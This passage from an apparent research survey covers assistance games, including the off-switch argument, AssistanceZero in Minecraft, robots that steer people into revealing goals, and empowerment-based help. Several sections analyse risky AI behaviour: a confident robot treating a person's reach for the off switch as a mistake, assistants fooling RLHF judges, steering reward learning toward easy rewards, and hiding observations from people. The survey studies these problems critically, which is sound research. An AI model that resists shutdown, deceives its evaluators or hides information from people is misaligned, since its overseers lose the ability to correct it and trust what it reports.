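The two-module system can't express the third plan, because that plan's later actions depend on an answer the system doesn't have yet. Shah and colleagues also considered alternating between the modules, for example ten steps of learning followed by ten of acting, and concluded that this doesn't fix the problem. If the crust is ready before Alice is back, the acting module picks a filling instead of waiting for her.

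Merging the modules also limits the questions the robot asks. A module that only learns the reward might ask Alice when she likes to eat, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens landed, since all of these are about her reward function. Under the formula for V, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change something the robot expects to do, so the robot has no reason to ask about aliens unless it expects them to land.

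The merged robot can also learn from Alice and help her within the same task. If it sees her collecting ingredients for a pie, it can fetch the mixing bowl, whereas a robot using IRL would watch her make this pie and help with the next one. To help this early, the merged robot needs to know enough about kitchens to be fairly sure what the ingredients are for.

Shah said that the paper describes optimal agents but not how to build them. An optimal agent would have to update a probability for every reward function Alice might have, which is intractable for any realistic problem.

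### The off switch

A robot rewarded only for delivering mugs earns more reward if nobody can switch it off. Hadfield-Menell argues in the thesis that uncertainty about what the person values can instead give the robot a reason to seek supervision.

Suppose someone has locked the door on the way round, a delivered mug is worth 7, and the robot keeps its beliefs about the rug. Crossing in 3 steps is then worth 4 − w, which is 4, 3 or −1, and staying switched off is worth 0. If the robot simply crosses, it expects 0.25. If it announces its plan and waits, a person who knows w will let it go in the first two cases and switch it off in the third, and the robot expects 0.96. If U is the unknown value of acting, the gain from letting the person decide is:

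E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could be above or below zero.

The argument depends on the person choosing well. If they make the wrong choice with probability ε, waiting is still worthwhile in this example as long as ε is below about 43%. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more certain. Suppose it has learned enough to assign 99% probability to U = 3 and 1% to U = −1. Waiting is then better only if the person errs less than about once in 300 times. If the person errs once in 100 times, the robot goes ahead because it expects 2.96 from doing so and 2.94 from waiting. Any penalty for waiting also favors going ahead.

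Critics reply that the incentive disappears once the robot is confident. This does little harm if the robot is right, since it would be ignoring a mistake, but a robot can be confident and wrong. After three demonstrations, the learner that misjudged what the operator could do with the joystick was 99.9% sure that the person liked spilling coffee. If the person reached for the switch, it would treat that as a mistake. A robot whose set of candidate rewards leaves out the true one can also become confident and wrong, and more evidence may only make it more confident.

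So the off-switch argument gives the most protection early on, when the robot has learned little. It is a good reason for the robot to keep some probability on its model of the person being wrong, as the robots that estimated β did when they could not explain a push. It does not justify leaving the switch under the robot's control.

### When the person can't correct the robot

The inference ceiling that Lazarski and Fisac found in ordinary IRL can also leave a robot stuck in this way. In their task, a person and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks, two of which are already in place. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block and then the robot places the other, earning 1 for each correct block and −1 for each wrong one.

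Suppose the person wants A, but the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure they want B. They end up with B wherever the person puts their block. If the person puts it on top, the robot infers B and places its own at the side. If the person puts it at the side, which fits both shapes, the robot still thinks B more likely and puts its own on top.

A pedagogic robot solves this problem by assuming that the person chooses blocks to inform a literal robot. In the block game, it therefore takes a block at the side to mean A and a block on top to mean B. It then builds the right shape whatever its starting belief.

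Lazarski and Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning, from a literal robot to a pedagogic one, gives an optimal solution to the whole game if every goal has its own signal and signalling doesn't lower the reward. The computation then takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side. Many games don't meet these conditions. The office-supplies game meets neither, because three actions can't separate infinitely many values of θ, and making one of each lowers the value of the person's own batch.

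As with the pavement and the grass, the pedagogic robot does better than the literal one only if enough people teach. With a 20% chance that the person wants A, the literal robot earns 1.6 on average, whether or not the person signals. The pedagogic robot earns 2 with someone who signals, but only 1.2 with someone who builds as if alone, because half of those who want B happen to place their block at the side. It therefore does better only if more than half of people signal.

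### How good a pair can get

Most assistance games have no such shortcut. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, ask what a human and an assistant can achieve by learning together over many rounds. In each round, the human sees the current preference θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both receive a reward between 0 and 1. After T rounds, the *α-assistance regret* is:

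α × (the total reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (the total reward earned)

This standard is demanding because the best pair may use a private code like the one about the table and the vase. With 10 preferences and 5 actions for each player, there are also 5¹⁵ pairs, or about 31 billion.

The problem becomes manageable because the assistant's policy works like a menu, with one response for each human action. The human picks the item that best suits their preference. Adding an item helps less when the menu is already good, a property called submodularity. Efficient algorithms for such problems are known to achieve at least a share α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that both players can learn in reasonable time to earn at least this share, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as T^(3/4), where T is the number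 of rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore halves when the number of rounds grows about sixteenfold. If the players start with a shared table that translates sequences of human actions into assistant policies, a fourfold increase is enough to halve it.

They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better share unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games can be much easier.

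The positive result requires a lot of the human, who must also run an algorithm, recomputing a good pair of policies from all past preferences and changing strategy rarely enough for the assistant to adapt. The assistant also sees the reward after every round, which the robots in the kitchen never do. The theorems therefore apply more directly to pairs of programs than to a person with a new robot.

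### Building houses in Minecraft

Until recently, experiments on assistance games used small grids with around ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the building game Minecraft, where an assistant that can't see the plan helps someone build a house. The world is a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 places, each holding one of ten block types (including air). There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and more than 20,000 actions. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns a reward of 1, and each incorrect one a reward of −1. The goals come from a collection of houses, and the test houses did not appear in training.

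Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, using a simulated person as its partner. The simulated person finished 70.8% of a house alone and 71.6% with the assistant, which built almost nothing. Most blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place very few. They then tried rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. This helped slightly, but they warn that it changes the game, because the assistant could gain by stopping the person from building. With the best version of PPO, the assistant built 7.2% of the house.

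Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from choosing an action. It adapts AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go by searching through possible continuations. That search needs to know the result and the reward of each move, and in an assistance game both depend on a goal that the assistant can't see. So a neural network that reads the history of play makes four predictions:

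- which action to consider
- how well the rest of the game will go
- which block belongs in each place
- what the person will do next

The search uses the last two to simulate the future. After each batch of games, the network trains on the real goals, the person's actual moves, the rewards that followed and the actions the search preferred. With the same simulated person, this assistant built 27% of the house and cut the person's block placements and removals from 200 to 158. After training, it did just as well without the search.

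The simulated person matters as much as the algorithm. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people, with an experienced player as the assistant in half of the games, and compared eight models of human play. Models trained only to earn reward predicted people's moves badly and finished at least 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Models that copied the recordings predicted moves well but finished at most 41%, because their small errors accumulated. The most useful kind, called piKL, runs a search that starts from the copied behaviour. The version they chose finished 75% and predicted moves nearly as well as the best model that only copied.

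They used this model to compare the assistant with two others, built to resemble the early stages of training a commercial language model. One learned to predict a builder's next move without seeing the plan and acted when it was confident, much as autocomplete does. The other started from the first assistant and learned to imitate the experienced player.

| Assistant | House finished | Person's block actions | Built by the assistant |
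|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the next move | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real people then built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. On a five-point scale, they rated its helpfulness 3.1 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the others. Nobody had programmed a rule for this, because the assistant in an assistance game treats a broken block as more evidence about the plan.

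### The case against separate training phases

Developers usually train chat assistants first to predict text, then to imitate good answers, and finally with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which optimises answers for people's approval. Laidlaw and colleagues object that RLHF rewards an assistant for misleading its judges. RLHF also scores one reply at a time, so a clarifying question looks worse than a confident guess. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the person's real goal over the whole interaction.

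The Minecraft results support only part of this. Laidlaw and colleagues did not test RLHF itself, because they saw no good way to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The imitator had only nine recorded games to learn from, while AssistanceZero could train against a simulated person for as long as needed. AssistanceZero also relied on separate phases, in which the researchers collected recordings, fitted a model of people, froze it and trained the assistant against it. While it works, the assistant learns only which house the person wants, and it has not learned to interpret someone who builds in a way that was missing from the recordings.

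For language models, they suggest treating each message as an action and a written task description as θ. One model would play the user and another would judge whether the conversation completed the task. The assistant would then gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, though it could still gain by fooling the judge. Someone also has to write task descriptions that capture what users want.

Shah doubts that assistance games are the natural fit for systems made by large-scale deep learning. In the TalkRL interview, he suggested that evaluating particular behaviours, including hypothetical ones that people have searched for, may suit these systems better than trying to pin down an objective that covers every case. He separated how developers train a system from how the trained system behaves. Human feedback could produce a system that acts like the assistant in an assistance game, asking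 when it is unsure and preparing what it can. Shah still believed that AI systems should reason in this way, though he had no plans to do more research on the mathematics. That division seems sensible, because the pie example is convincing even if no one can solve the POMDP behind it.

### Steering people to get evidence

A robot that plans for what it will learn can also act so that it learns more. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) built a cooking robot that does this without asking questions. It looks for *critical decision points*, situations in which people with different goals would do different things next. For example, salad and stew share most of their ingredients. The robot fetches the shared ones and leaves the kale to the person, who reveals which meal they are making by putting the kale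 in the bowl or the pan.

The robot looks four moves ahead and scores each possible future on how much the person's next choice would reveal and how well its own moves would suit many recipes. In simulations with 30 recipes, a meal took 18.7 steps on average, and the pair needed 0.70 extra. They needed 7.02 extra steps when the robot sought information more directly, and 11.0 when it updated its beliefs and helped with the most likely meal. The simulated cooks followed the same recipes that the robot's goal predictor had trained on. Ghose and colleagues also tested a physical robot on two meals, with one of the researchers as its partner, so there is little evidence yet about how other people react to being left with the steps that reveal which meal they want.

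The same approach helped the robot catch the person sooner in a game of hide-and-seek. Getting someone to reveal their goal is useful for both helping and opposing them, and whether the robot helps or opposes depends only on its reward.

Stuart Armstrong has warned of the related danger that an agent which learns its reward while acting may steer the learning towards a reward that is easy to earn. An ideal player of an assistance game has no reason to do this. The draw at the start fixes θ, and under the robot's own model, its belief after any experiment will on average equal its current belief. If it gives w = 5 a probability of 71%, it can't expect to lower that probability by wording a question cleverly.

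The danger returns when the reward learner and the planner use different models of the person. Suppose the reward learner treats every uninterrupted trip as approval, while the planner's model includes the person's nap after lunch. The planner can then predict that crossing the rug at two o'clock will lower the estimated penalty for crossing it. A single model used for both learning and planning would account for the nap and not treat the silence as evidence. Most systems learn rewards in one module and plan in another, so they lack this protection.

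Even an ideal assistant may do things that look like deception. In the games so far, both players see the whole state. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues drop this assumption in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* and prove that an optimal assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human can observe, even when the human plays optimally.

A robot can sometimes help a person by hiding information. Suppose a person is choosing a route from two live pictures on a tablet, and the robot has noticed that one floor is wet, which the pictures don't show. If the robot can only blank a picture, and both understand a blank picture as a warning, its best move is to blank the picture of the wet route. A robot might also hide the prices of two jams to learn which one a person likes, if the person would otherwise always take the cheaper one. Banning all such interference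 would make both robots less helpful, but without a ban it is hard to tell them from a robot that hides its mistakes. The first robot wouldn't need to hide anything if it could say that the floor is wet, and the second could ask which jam the person likes.

### Helping without inferring a reward

Many of these difficulties come from having to infer what the person wants. *AvE* (2020) avoids this with *empowerment*, a measure of how much a person's actions can influence what happens to them. The assistant's reward is:

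(ordinary reward, such as avoiding collisions) + c × (the person's empowerment)

A person who can reliably reach 4 places has 2 bits of empowerment. If the robot moves a box that blocks a doorway so that they can reach 8, their empowerment rises to 3 bits. The robot doesn't have to guess where they are going. It can compute empowerment directly in small environments with finitely many states, but has to approximate it in more realistic ones.

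There is also some theory to connect empowerment with reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) considers people with many possible rewards who choose by the Boltzmann formula, on a scale where returns lie between 0 and 1. As the discount approaches 1, the information that a person's next few actions carry about their reward is at most:

(β/e × expected return)²

If the robot arranges things so that people's actions depend strongly on what they want, people's expected return can't be too low. With β = 5 and 0.25 nats of information, the expected return must be at least 0.27. This bound applies to the average over the possible rewards, so it doesn't guarantee much to any particular person.

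Empowerment suits a robot that has little evidence about its user or can't model the user's limits. If someone spills coffee because of a bad joystick, the robot steadies the cup and can't conclude that they wanted to spill it. But people often want one thing done and have no use for more options. If someone wants their mug washed, a robot that maximises their empowerment may instead leave it within reach, next to the sink and the bin, so that they can either wash it or throw it away.
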